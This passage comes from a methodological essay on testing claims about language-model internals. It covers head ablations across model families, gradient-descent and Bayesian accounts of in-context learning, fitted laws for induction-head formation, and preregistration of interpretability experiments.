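When a claim about attention heads fails on a new model family, the claim may be false, or it may be true of fewer models than its authors thought. The researchers may also have picked the wrong heads in the new model.

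Gao and Gao found a clear case of this last problem. They worked out their account mainly in Qwen3-4B, where removing 24 brake heads raised the margin (the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label) by 1.39 nats. They then removed 288 heads from Llama-3.2-3B, one at a time. No head changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 changed it by no more than 0.03. From this test alone, they might have concluded that Llama has no brakes. But when they removed the 24 highest-ranked candidates together, on new prompts, the margin rose by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

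A familiar score can also pick out heads that do a different job. The Llama heads with the highest induction scores suppressed the copying of labels, and removing them raised the margin by about a nat. A test can also miss working induction heads. Llama showed no preference for the next word in the lists of 500 words, probably because the prompt gave it no reason to copy, but it copied lists of letters almost perfectly until Bajaj and colleagues removed its induction heads.

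Gao and Gao also set out what should count as a replication. They would consider their account false if a fourth model did the task without the parts that follow from how attention works. Other details, such as which heads do a job and how many there are, can vary. A link in the circuit replicates if the same intervention has an effect in the same direction, the confidence interval excludes zero and the control has almost no effect. These rules are useful, but they appear in the same paper as the results, and no dated record shows that they came first.

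One effect on behaviour found in Qwen did not replicate in SmolLM3-3B. Removing the heads that detect repeated labels lowered Qwen's margin on prompts with repeated labels, but removing the corresponding heads in SmolLM3-3B raised the margin by 0.90 nats. Gao and Gao suggest that those heads also carry other information. They may be right, but they limited their claim about behaviour to Qwen after seeing this failure.

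Researchers can separate these explanations better if they decide beforehand when a test is valid. Quirke (2026) did this in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, a study of arithmetic and similar tasks without few-shot examples. In one experiment, Quirke tried to switch a model from addition to subtraction, or the reverse, by changing its activations. The result counted only if the model could solve enough of the problems unaided and the intervention measurably changed its output, among other conditions. The test met the conditions in Qwen, and the switch failed. The Llama result could easily have passed for a second failure, but the test there was invalid under these rules, so Quirke counted it as no evidence either way.

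A team testing function-vector heads on a held-out family could do something similar by fixing four things before opening it:

1. How to find the heads. For example, the team could score every head on a listed set of tasks and take the top 2%.
2. How to check that these are the right heads. A rule that takes the top 2% always returns some heads, even in a model where none of them does the job.
3. What should happen when the team removes them, including how much more damage they should do than random heads.
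4. Which models the claim covers, such as those above a certain size that can do the tasks when intact.

Yin and Steinhardt added function vectors to prompts with shuffled answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy in every model except Pythia 2.8B. Because it worked in Llama 2, that model's low scores do not necessarily mean that Yin and Steinhardt had picked the wrong heads there.

If the heads fail the check, the test cannot show whether the account is true of that model. The team may need a better way to find them, and if several good methods fail, the model may not have such heads. If the heads pass but removing them does not have the predicted effect, the claim is false as stated, provided it covers that model. The team can restrict the claim to the families where it held, but that restriction is a post-hoc explanation until someone tests it on another family. An unreleased family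 is the safest choice, because neither the team nor anyone whose work it has read can have seen the results.

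## Equations: deduced, cross-validated or fitted

An equation can be tested more severely than a prediction of direction alone, because it specifies an amount. Researchers who study in-context learning often write that an equation "predicts" a model's behavior, but they use the word for three procedures of very different strength. Some deduce a consequence from a theory and check whether it holds for a model. Others use cross-validation, fitting an equation to most of the data and checking how well it matches the rest. Others fit an equation to all their data and report how close the fit is.

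### Gradient descent in a single layer

Von Oswald and colleagues constructed an attention layer whose weights perform one step of gradient descent. To test the gradient-descent account, they compared it with a layer of the same kind that they trained in the usual way.

Each prompt contained ten examples of a random linear rule, with inputs between −1 and 1, and a new input whose output had to be predicted. The theory left the step size open, so it was chosen by searching for the value that gave the lowest loss over 10,000 tasks. On 10,000 validation tasks, the trained layer and the constructed one gave almost identical predictions. Averaging their weights, after correcting for scale, gave a layer that performed just as well, which suggests that training had found the same solution as the construction rather than a different one that worked equally well.

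They also tested the layer on inputs from a wider range than those used in training. Gradient descent does badly on such inputs because a step size that suits small inputs overshoots on large ones. The trained layer did badly in the same way and to the same degree. A layer that had learned some other method for the training range would probably have made different errors. As with the wavelength of sodium light, the researchers determined the one unknown, here the step size, on one set of tasks and had nothing left to adjust on the next.

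The layer, however, is so simple that it can compute only a narrow range of functions. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) notes that other researchers later showed that a layer of this kind achieves its lowest possible loss by performing gradient descent. Successful training was therefore likely to produce gradient descent, although nobody had proved this when von Oswald and colleagues ran the experiment.

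The theory did less well with deeper models. If one layer performs one step, a stack of K layers should perform K steps. The trained models with two and five layers did better than that, which von Oswald and colleagues call somewhat surprising. They found a closer match in a variant they named GD++, which also transforms the inputs before each step, multiplying them by

H(X) = I − γXXᵀ

where X holds the example inputs, I is the identity matrix and γ is a number they tuned. With γ set correctly, GD++ matched a two-layer model that used the same weights in both layers. To match the five-layer model, they had to tune a separate step size and a separate γ for every layer, ten numbers in all.

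GD++ therefore looks like a post-hoc explanation of the deeper models, but a fairly good one, because it also matched them on inputs outside the training range. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* proposes instead that transformers learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Von Oswald and colleagues describe GD++ as a curvature correction, so the two proposals may be more similar than they sound. Neither supports the original deduction that K layers perform K steps of plain gradient descent.

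### The order of the examples

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) asked whether the gradient-descent account holds for language models trained on ordinary text. They point out that showing a transformer can have weights that perform gradient descent does not show that ordinary training produces such weights. Von Oswald and colleagues had trained their models only on prompts of the kind used to test them.

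Shen and colleagues deduced a consequence of the hypothesis that in-context learning is gradient descent, which they could check without finding the mechanism. If putting examples in the prompt is equivalent to updating the model on them with some algorithm, the two procedures must give the same output for every set of examples in every order, so reordering the examples must affect both equally. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples before it changes any weights, so their order makes no difference. If in-context learning is gradient descent, the order of the examples in a prompt should make no difference either.

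They gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, in ten different orders. They then measured how much the probability of each token in the vocabulary varied between orders. The probabilities varied far more when the examples were in the prompt than when the researchers trained the model on them. This was true even when they trained with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, which took the examples in small batches and so depended somewhat on their order. Qwen-7B and GPT-J showed the same pattern.

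Shen and colleagues cite earlier studies that had already found in-context learning to be highly sensitive to order. That hardly weakens the argument, since nobody built the gradient-descent account to fit this sensitivity, which contradicts it.

It is harder to tell which version of the account the result contradicts. Shen and colleagues tested a universal claim, that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent in any pretrained transformer and on any well-defined task, and they admit that this may be too strong. Von Oswald and colleagues had proposed a narrower claim, that the model updates a small implicit model inside itself. Nobody knows where such a model would be in LLaMA. Shen and colleagues tried training only the value weights of one layer, in the middle of the network or near the end, and still found a large gap between in-context learning and gradient descent. They could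 not search every possible subset of weights, so they may have missed the relevant one.

In a second experiment, Shen and colleagues compared prompting with training on one, two, four or eight examples from four datasets, looking at the ten most probable tokens after each procedure. These tokens were much more similar between two prompts with the same examples in different orders than between either prompt and the trained model. Training also needed far more data. On AG News, its accuracy was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512.

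With a single example, however, at least one version of gradient descent came close to the accuracy of prompting on each dataset, though no single version did so on all of them. A researcher who chose the best match for each dataset afterwards could have published this as confirmation. Shen and colleagues treat the inconsistency as a reason for doubt and conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

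Their argument about sparsity is weaker. At LLaMA's size, the constructed layer would have more than 99.99% of its query and key weights equal to zero, whereas far fewer of LLaMA's own weights are close to zero. But von Oswald and colleagues had explained that their construction is not unique, because only certain products of the weight matrices have to match. Very sparse matrices are a feature of the version they wrote down, so LLaMA's lack of them does not refute the theory.

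### A condition that a Bayesian learner must meet

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, deduced a test for the Bayesian account in a similar way. They considered data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. Statisticians call such data exchangeable. After seeing n observations Z₁ … Zₙ, a Bayesian learner must satisfy

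p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁ … Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁ … Zₙ)

for every possible outcome z and every k greater than zero. This is the martingale condition. It means that the learner gives an outcome the same probability on the next observation as on the tenth or hundredth one after that.

The condition follows because a Bayesian learner assumes that every observation in such data comes from the same unknown source, such as a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. The learner's forecast is a weighted average over the possible biases, which is the same for every future flip.

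Suppose the learner starts with all biases equally likely and sees seven heads in ten flips. Its probability of heads on the next flip is then 8/12, or 2/3. Now let it make up the next flip itself, using that probability, and treat the result as real. If it makes up a head, its probability rises to 9/13, and if it makes up a tail, the probability falls to 8/13. On average it is

(2/3 × 9/13) + (1/3 × 8/13) = 2/3

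which is exactly where it started. The learner cannot discover anything about the coin from flips it invented.

Researchers can run the same check on a language model by letting it continue a list of observations and seeing whether its predictions change on average. Falck and colleagues call a systematic change an introspective hallucination, because the model has in effect created knowledge by querying itself. In their example, a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model fails the check, its forecast for a patient can depend on whether it predicts that patient's result first or last.

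Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three artificial problems with known true distributions. The condition held when the models generated short continuations, but the predictions drifted on longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. They concluded that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

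This is a strong kind of test because the Bayesian account was public in 2021, and the condition follows from it by proof and has no constants to adjust. The choice of continuation length still mattered, since a team that tried only short continuations would have reported that the models passed. Falck and colleagues report results for both short and long ones.

Their conclusion is a little broader than the proof allows. The condition applies to a learner that assumes order carries no information. Language models learn from text, where order nearly always matters, so a model's predictions might reasonably allow for the pattern in a long list of numbers to change as the list goes on. The model could then break the condition while still following Bayes' rule. The experiment rules out exact Bayesian inference about a fixed source, at least for these models and problems. The sensitivity to order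 that Shen and colleagues describe is also evidence against such inference, because a learner doing it would ignore the order of the examples.

Many supporters of the Bayesian account claim only that models are approximately Bayesian, and the condition doesn't specify how much drift an approximation may show. Until someone sets a limit, supporters can describe almost any drift as approximation error.

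### Cross-validating an equation for belief

Bigelow and colleagues propose a looser Bayesian account in the form of an equation. It covers in-context learning together with steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to push a model towards some behaviour. Let o be the odds that the model's answer fits a certain concept, such as a persona. Then

log o = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log odds before any examples or steering, m is the strength of the steering, and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The constants are a, the effect of each unit of steering; γ, the weight of the examples; and α, which controls how quickly additional examples lose their effect. An ideal learner with the simple likelihood that Bigelow and colleagues assume would count every example equally, which means α = 0. They added α because earlier studies had found that real models accumulate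 evidence more slowly. The equation therefore already departs from exact Bayesian inference, so a violation of the martingale condition does not directly refute it.

Because the terms add up, steering should change how many examples a model needs. Setting log o to zero gives the number at which the two kinds of answer are equally likely:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With the invented values b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, the model needs 16 examples without steering, about 7 with a steering strength of 1, and about 28 with a strength of −1.

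Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They showed the model up to 128 answers that matched a persona, then asked whether it would say certain statements. They used five personas, including narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning, and chose datasets on which they expected to see the whole learning curve within 128 examples. For each persona, they averaged the model's answers at 25 values of N and 29 steering strengths, which gave 725 averages. They then fitted the four constants separately for each persona.

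For the cross-validation, they divided the 29 strengths into ten groups of neighbouring values, nine of three and one of two. They left out one group at a time, fitted the constants to the other nine, and used the equation to calculate the left-out averages. The correlation between the calculated and actual values was 0.98, averaged over the five personas.

That is a check against overfitting, which was never the main danger with four constants and 725 averages. The more serious limitation is that the values left out were so close to those used for fitting. Between −1 and 1, the strengths are only 0.1 apart. If the researchers leave out 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, they still fit the equation to the results at 0 and 0.4, for the same model and persona and all 25 values of N. Drawing a straight line between the neighbouring results might do nearly as well, but Bigelow and colleagues do not report that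 comparison. The test therefore mostly involves interpolation. Only the groups at the two ends of the range, which reach strengths of 3 and −3, require a little extrapolation beyond the fitted data.

Correlation is also a lenient measure here. The model's answers go from almost never to almost always matching the persona, with a long plateau near 100%, so any curve that rose in roughly the right place would correlate highly with them.

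The equation did about as well on other models, with correlations of 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The correlation was 0.96 in a task where the model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences, but it fell to 0.87 for personas that the model already leaned towards, such as an interest in science. These results suggest that the form of the equation is quite widely useful. But Bigelow and colleagues refitted the constants for each combination of model and dataset, so they did not use one model to predict another.

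The researchers report that the equation stops working under very strong steering, when the answers drift back towards 50% whatever the number of examples. They tested steering strengths up to 10 in both directions but fitted the equation only to the range where the effect was regular. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

### Which of the three predictions were new

Bigelow and colleagues label three of their claims as predictions. The first is that the probability of a matching answer follows an S-shaped curve as N^(1−α) increases. Other researchers had already reported such sudden learning curves, and Bigelow and colleagues begin by replicating them and say that their equation explains them. They also chose the power of N to agree with earlier work. The first claim is therefore accommodation, although the exact shape of the curve goes beyond what was known.

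The paper also predicts an S-shaped response to the strength of the steering. It derives this from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model stores a concept as a direction in its activations. Under this hypothesis, each equal step along that direction adds the same amount to the log odds. The paper does not make clear whether anyone had already observed the curve.

The third prediction is that the effects of examples and steering add in the log odds, which determines the boundary between the two kinds of behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues present this as new, and it is the most interesting of the three because it could easily have been false. For instance, steering might have had twice the effect once the prompt contained a few examples. The calculated values of N* correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones.

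Additivity allows a much stricter test than the one they ran. Researchers could fit b, γ and α using only the results without steering, and fit a using only the results without examples. Those results make up 53 of the 725 averages. The equation would then predict the other 672, which all combine examples with steering, with no constants left to adjust. If the two influences were not additive, this test would be much more likely to show it. For a model that has already been tested, it would only be a stricter analysis of old data, but for a new model, a team could publish the 672 predictions before running any of the combinations.

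### A fitted law for when induction heads form

Tatsuya Aoyama, Ethan Gotlieb Wilcox and Nathan Schneider, in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give an equation for when induction heads appear during training. Training proceeds in updates, each of which adjusts the weights once. If B is the batch size (the number of text sequences per update) and C is the context size (the number of tokens in each sequence), induction heads begin to form after

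U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

updates. For B = 16 and C = 1,024 this gives about 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16 × 1,024 tokens, so the model has read about 46 million tokens by then.

Aoyama and colleagues measured the point in each model where the strongest head's induction score starts to climb, then found the constants in this equation by regression. They did not deduce it from a theory of how the heads form. They had also included model size, but dropped it because it made no detectable difference. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares simple empirical laws in deep learning with Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Such a law can be accurate and useful long before anyone can derive it from first principles, but its accuracy on new cases needs checking.

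The paper's headline figure, a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed number of tokens, measures how well the equation fits the models used in the regression. According to an appendix, those 35 models include the six Pythia models, which other researchers had trained, so the Pythia results are not a test on a held-out family.

The correlation is also less impressive than it looks, because Aoyama and colleagues convert updates to tokens by multiplying both the predicted and the observed number by the same factor, B × C, the number of tokens per update. A rule that heads always form after 3,000 updates would be wrong, and it could not predict any variation in the number of updates. Yet for the 50-million-parameter models in the fit, its token counts would correlate at about 0.98, on logarithmic scales, with those from the published law.

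The cross-validation results are more informative. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to 28 models at a time and used it to predict when heads form in the other seven. R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average, ranged from 0.77 to 0.93, so the law captures most of the variation in when heads form. However, all six Pythia models have the same batch size and context size, so unless all six were held out together, the researchers fitted the law to some of them before predicting the others.

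For six combinations of B and C, Aoyama and colleagues trained two more models with different random seeds. The measured figures below are averages over three seeds:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates according to the law | Updates measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
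| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The law's predictions are within 15% for three of the combinations and off by about a quarter to more than a third for the others. The worst error is at the largest context size. According to the law, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 should reduce the number of updates by 35%, but the measured reduction was only 11%.

In further runs with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, the heads seemed to form later at the largest context sizes, whereas the law implies that they always form earlier when the context is longer. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context makes the right earlier token harder to find, and that this eventually outweighs the benefit of seeing more text per update. They consider this explanation plausible but say it needs more work, and they acknowledge that the law may hold only below some context size.

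The data also cover a narrower range than Aoyama and colleagues describe. They write that the law holds over more than three orders of magnitude in model size and five in tokens per update, but the ranges they give are 50 million to 7 billion parameters, a factor of 140, and 500 to 2 million tokens, a factor of 4,000.

A second equation in the same paper shows how a fit can fail on a new kind of data. It concerns whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it the second time. They fitted a boundary to the results:

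reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

Heads generally formed above this line. The researchers then generated text from other artificial distributions and set both quantities to 90%, far above the line. Heads formed in all six datasets where each token depended on the one before it. Judging by where heads attend, they did not form in the three datasets whose underlying distribution had no such dependence, but other measures showed behaviour like that of induction heads in some of these models.

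### How to test the law in advance

Aoyama and colleagues could have made their test much stronger without training more models. They could have fitted the law to the 29 of the 35 models they had trained themselves, then used it to predict the results for Pythia. This would have meant extrapolating to twice their largest batch size and to models up to 20 times as large. Anyone can still do this with the published data. It would show how far the law depends on the Pythia models, but the choice of variables and the decision to drop model size were already based on all 35 models.

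A proper advance test would use a combination for which the law and simpler ideas give different predictions. One candidate is a batch size of 1,024 with a context of 64, for which the law predicts about 3,400 updates. If only the number of tokens per update mattered, the figure should be the same as for a batch size of 64 with a context of 1,024, which is about 1,700 under the law. If larger batches stopped helping beyond 128, as may have happened in some of the later runs, it would be about 7,200. A team could commit to a range of 30% either side of the law's figure, roughly 2,300 to 4,400 updates, which would exclude both alternatives.

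The team would also have to fix the induction score, the method for finding where it starts to rise, the training text, the learning rate and the number of seeds. Aoyama and colleagues used four measures of induction, and the exponent for batch size ranged from 0.37 to 0.59 depending on the measure. With a model of 50 million parameters, each run would need fewer than a billion tokens.

The law would be harder to test on someone else's model family, because the heads form before most developers save their first copy (checkpoint) of the model. Aoyama and colleagues found that Pythia was the only available family with early enough checkpoints. The first OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, when the heads have probably already formed. Researchers would need a new family's developers to save many checkpoints in the first few thousand updates, and would need to publish their predicted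 figure before anyone looked at those checkpoints.

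## Preregistering experiments on model internals

A preregistration is a dated record of a study's hypotheses, measures and success criteria, made before the data exist or before the researchers have looked at them. For example, a team can preregister a forecast about a new model family by publishing it before anyone opens the family's checkpoints. Researchers in medicine and psychology have preregistered studies for years. Several studies of neural network internals used preregistration in 2026, and many of the registered predictions failed.

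### The procedure

For an experiment on a model's internal parts, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Write down the hypothesis and the models it covers. "Function-vector heads matter for few-shot learning" is too vague, because almost any damage would confirm it.
2. Fix the measure. This includes the prompts, the rule for choosing heads and whatever will replace their output.
3. Set a pass mark, such as a drop in accuracy at least ten percentage points larger than random heads cause.
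4. Decide which results would count against the hypothesis and which would settle nothing. Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, chose the smallest effect that would matter and compared the confidence interval with it. An interval wholly above that minimum corroborates the prediction, one wholly below it falsifies the prediction, and one that includes it is inconclusive. If the planned comparison turns out to be impossible, the result is undefined.
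5. Put a dated copy of the plan where other people can see it.
6. Run the test once. *Readable Is Not Steerable*, a study of models of fluid flow, kept three test sets behind a program that refused to open them unless the registration was in the repository and unmodified.
7. Report every outcome and every departure from the plan.

Departures from the registered plan are common, and they do little harm if readers can see them. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) describes a change made seven minutes after the first plan was filed, following two short trial runs but before any evaluation. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) reports a worse problem. Its registration described parts of the set-up wrongly and had no dated correction, so the paper claims preregistration only for the list of properties, the split between development and test models, and the pass rules. Singh (2026),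 in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, lists the decisions that changed the main result and the direction of each change.

### Where to keep the record

Some researchers keep the plan only in their own files. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) uses "pre-registered" for plans kept this way, with a recorded time and a hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so any edit to the file changes the hash. Only someone who saw the hash before the experiment can use it to verify that the plan is unaltered.

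A public code repository is better because outsiders can look at the plan and may keep copies of it. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports four preregistered studies, but its precise references are to a private repository, so readers cannot check them. The plan for the fourth study is also on the Open Science Framework, a third-party registry.

A registry such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted puts its own date on a plan and keeps the original version, so readers can see what changed later and judge how much it matters. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) documents such changes. The researchers registered forecasts about OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they improved their method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, and nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They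 later found an error in the registered estimates for a rival method, and correcting it made that method look better.

A registered report adds peer review to preregistration. The researchers send a journal their question and methods before collecting data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow it. Reviewers can object to a weak control while there is still time to improve it, and the researchers have less reason to hide a failed prediction. The drawback for work on language models is that review can take months, and other people may publish analyses of the same model in the meantime.

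### A sample registration

Suppose a developer has just released a model family called Delta, with 1.5, 4 and 12 billion parameters. A team wants to test Yin and Steinhardt's claim that function-vector heads do more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy, but less for token-loss difference. Kapl and colleagues saw the same split in their own models, so the claim has some support. The numbers below are only illustrative:

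| Item | What the team registers |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | In Delta 12B, removing function-vector heads lowers few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads does, and lowers token-loss difference less. |
| Prior knowledge | Nobody on the team has run a Delta model or seen an analysis of its heads. |
| Choosing heads | Score all heads on 26 listed tasks and on repeated random tokens. Take the top 2% on each score, then drop any head that is in both groups. |
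| Validity checks | The intact model answers at least half of the few-shot prompts correctly. Adding the function vector a third of the way through the layers, at strength 1, raises accuracy on prompts without examples by at least 20 points. |
| Removal | Replace each head's output with its average over a listed set of prompts. |
| Controls | 100 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the function-vector group. |
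| Measures | Accuracy with ten examples on 19 other listed tasks, and the loss on token 50 minus the loss on token 500 in 5,000 listed texts. |
| Pass | The function-vector heads lower accuracy by at least 5 points more than the induction heads, and the induction heads lower token-loss difference by at least 0.02 nats more than the function-vector heads. Both 95% confidence intervals lie wholly above these marks. The function-vector heads also do more harm to accuracy than 95 of the 100 random sets. |
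| Counts against | Either interval lies wholly below its mark, or the function-vector heads do not beat the random sets. |
| Inconclusive or invalid | Any other result is inconclusive. If a validity check fails, the test is invalid. |
| Run | Run the published script once. If it crashes, restart it with the same random seed. |
| Report | Results for every task and all three sizes, with a dated list of changes. Only the 12-billion-parameter model decides the outcome. |

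The two-part prediction makes the test harder to pass by luck. Someone who thought function-vector heads were simply more important would expect removing them to do more damage on both measures, while someone who thought induction heads do most in-context learning of every kind would expect removing induction heads to reduce few-shot accuracy more.

The wording about choosing heads also matters, because a team that ranked heads by the absolute size of their effect could mix helpful heads with heads that counteract them, like those in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, and see little change. The function-vector score has a sign, so choosing the heads with the highest scores avoids this problem on the tasks used for scoring.

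The team fixes the layer and strength of the inserted vector for a similar reason. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) rates function vectors by sweeping over layers and strengths. A sweep is reasonable for comparing vectors, but here it would give the heads many chances to pass the validity check.

Another of Kapl and colleagues' results could supply a secondary prediction. In their models, the damage from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. They had not predicted this pattern, so it would be useful to test it in a new model family.

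### Registered predictions about other behaviours

One researcher who trained small transformers on seven kinds of data registered predictions for two of them, mazes and web-server logs, in a public repository. The hypothesis was that a model's residual stream contains a piece of information only if the model needs it to predict the next token. To test this, the researcher trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read the information from the model, and compared its accuracy with that of a probe on an untrained model. The researcher predicted that the gap in accuracy would be no more than 0.10 for information the model did not need.

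Following a path through a maze does not require information about the starting cell, but the gap for the starting cell was 0.15. The researcher then suggested that attention copies forward whatever stood at a distinctive place in the input, whether or not the task requires it. This was a post-hoc explanation of the maze result, but the researcher also used it to predict in advance that the size of the first request in the server logs would be readable, with a gap of at least 0.10. The gap was 0.17. The original hypothesis failed again because a running count of large responses, which it predicted would be absent, had a gap of 0.22 even after a correction for position. The researcher counts the copying idea as having passed both tests, but only the server logs tested it, because the researcher had proposed it to explain the maze result.

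Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, registered predictions about a rule that a small model learns and then loses. Under the rule, "she" should follow "Sue cried because". The model got 94% of such test items right by step 925 of training but almost none by step 3,500, although the training text still contained examples of the rule. They proposed that a rule survives if the training text supports it often enough. Of the 42 predictions in their ledger, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. They had also named results that would refute seven groups of predictions, and two of those results occurred.

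All three scored predictions about destroying the rule by changing pronouns in the training text were right. Predictions about restoring it by adding examples were right three times and wrong three times, and no amount of added text brought the rule back. Both predictions from a theory of how much support a rule needs were wrong. One version of the altered text eliminated the pronoun rule as predicted, but it also damaged unrelated abilities in two of three runs. Li and Sreedhar did not count this as a success because their validity rule made the result unscoreable.

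Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and gets everything else right. They used 1,000 cases to find the layers that write the sign and to set the thresholds for passing. They then tested six predictions for each of five models on new cases, for example that late layers determine the sign, and that subtracting a certain direction from the activations changes the sign but subtracting a random direction of the same size does not.

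| Model | Confirmed | Near miss | Missed | Not scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Agarwal and colleagues' most interesting successful prediction was that subtracting the direction in Phi's late layers would change at most 10% of the errors, even though those layers clearly wrote the sign. It changed 6 of 145 errors, whereas the same method changed 46 of 80 in Mistral. They already had the first 1,000 cases for Phi and the lessons of earlier models, so the prediction was not blind.

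The total of 23 confirmed predictions out of 29 is slightly inflated. It includes a steering test on Llama that Agarwal and colleagues added later and label exploratory. They also count a reversed result as a near miss for Gemma but a miss for Qwen. For Gemma, they had registered layers 55 and 58, but the new cases pointed to layers 58 and 60. The main text reports the stronger effects at those layers, so the scorecard in the appendix is a better guide than the main text to how well they predicted Gemma's behaviour.

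In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical pass marks for a complete description of a tiny transformer that checks whether brackets match. They covered the model's output probabilities, its weights, and the effects of replacing or removing its parts. The average difference in output probabilities had to be below 0.0001 but was 1.74 times that. McCann explains that the other three tests were almost certain to pass because the description came from the model's own weights and the formula for predicting the effects was mathematically equivalent to measuring them. These three tests failed on models trained from other random seeds, where the correlation between predicted and measured effects was between 0.52 and 0.69, below the pass mark of 0.99.

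McCann reports one deviation from the original plan, a different way of keeping the weights small. But McCann also replaced the planned method of writing the description and the planned formula for predicting the effects of replacing parts. The original formula had given correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 and would have failed badly. The paper explains both changes, but a reader who looked only at the reported deviation would think that McCann had followed the plan almost exactly.

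Richards's single main prediction, about Gemma 2 2B, failed clearly, with an effect in the opposite direction. The experiment used features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into directions that are easier to interpret. Richards measured how much a small frame twists when carried around a loop in activation space, and predicted more twist per unit of area in planes built from two active features than in planes built from one active and one inactive feature. The planes built from two active features had about 25% less, a difference of −0.294 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from −0.440 to −0.149. Richards had revised the design once, before collecting any of the experiment's data. The prediction is false for this model and this measure, but the reversed effect is a post-hoc finding that needs its own test, and Richards leaves its cause open.

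### Registered predictions about in-context learning

None of those five studies concerns in-context learning, but at least three others from 2026 do. Two are about when induction heads form, and the third is about function vectors.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when a model starts to copy repeated sequences. Aoyama and colleagues' law predicts the same starting step for every model with the same batch and context size, but 30 of Howe's two-layer models, identical except for their random seeds, began copying between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An induction head depends on a previous-token head, so Howe watched for that head first. When a first-layer head's attention to the previous token reached 0.10, copying followed about 975 steps later.

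Howe then froze the rule that copying would begin between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The first blind test used ten new runs of a wider model on text with less repetition. Howe had required copying to begin inside the window in at least seven runs, and it did in all ten. With a new artificial language, it did in nine out of ten. The window is 300 steps wide, so placing it at the same training step in every run would probably have missed most of the original 30 runs.

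The rule later failed a test designed to break it. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay between the alarm and copying. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a ratio, predicting that copying starts at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, and this held in all five runs of a further blind test. Howe also built a language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself, and correctly predicted that the alarm would go off falsely there. All ten models that could not learn to copy set it off. A combined rule, which also required early signs of copying, gave no false alarms.

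Howe also reports several failed predictions, including that the previous-token head would form even in text without repetition. Howe had planned to compare forecasts only by how well they ranked the runs. A simple threshold on training loss did equally well on that measure, but it gave a median warning of just 50 steps. The study therefore supports the idea that previous-token heads come first, but it does not show that they set the timing.

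Howe also checked public models. In both generations of the OLMo family, the previous-token head appeared before copying, as predicted in the preregistration. At 8 billion tokens, the first OLMo model had a previous-token head but still copied poorly. OLMo's checkpoints therefore seem to capture part of the change, although Aoyama and colleagues had judged them too late to do so.

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, fitted a similar forecast to five Pythia models and froze its constants before applying it to six other public models. The median error was 5%. It stayed between 4.4% and 13.0% under six combinations of threshold and interpolation method, so it does not depend heavily on one choice of analysis. Forecasts based on 200 random heads had an error of 42.5%, about as bad as guessing. Dong also tried to trigger induction by adding repeated passages to the training text at a chosen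 step. Induction appeared in all ten runs well above a critical concentration of these passages, in four of five runs at that concentration, and in none of twelve below it.

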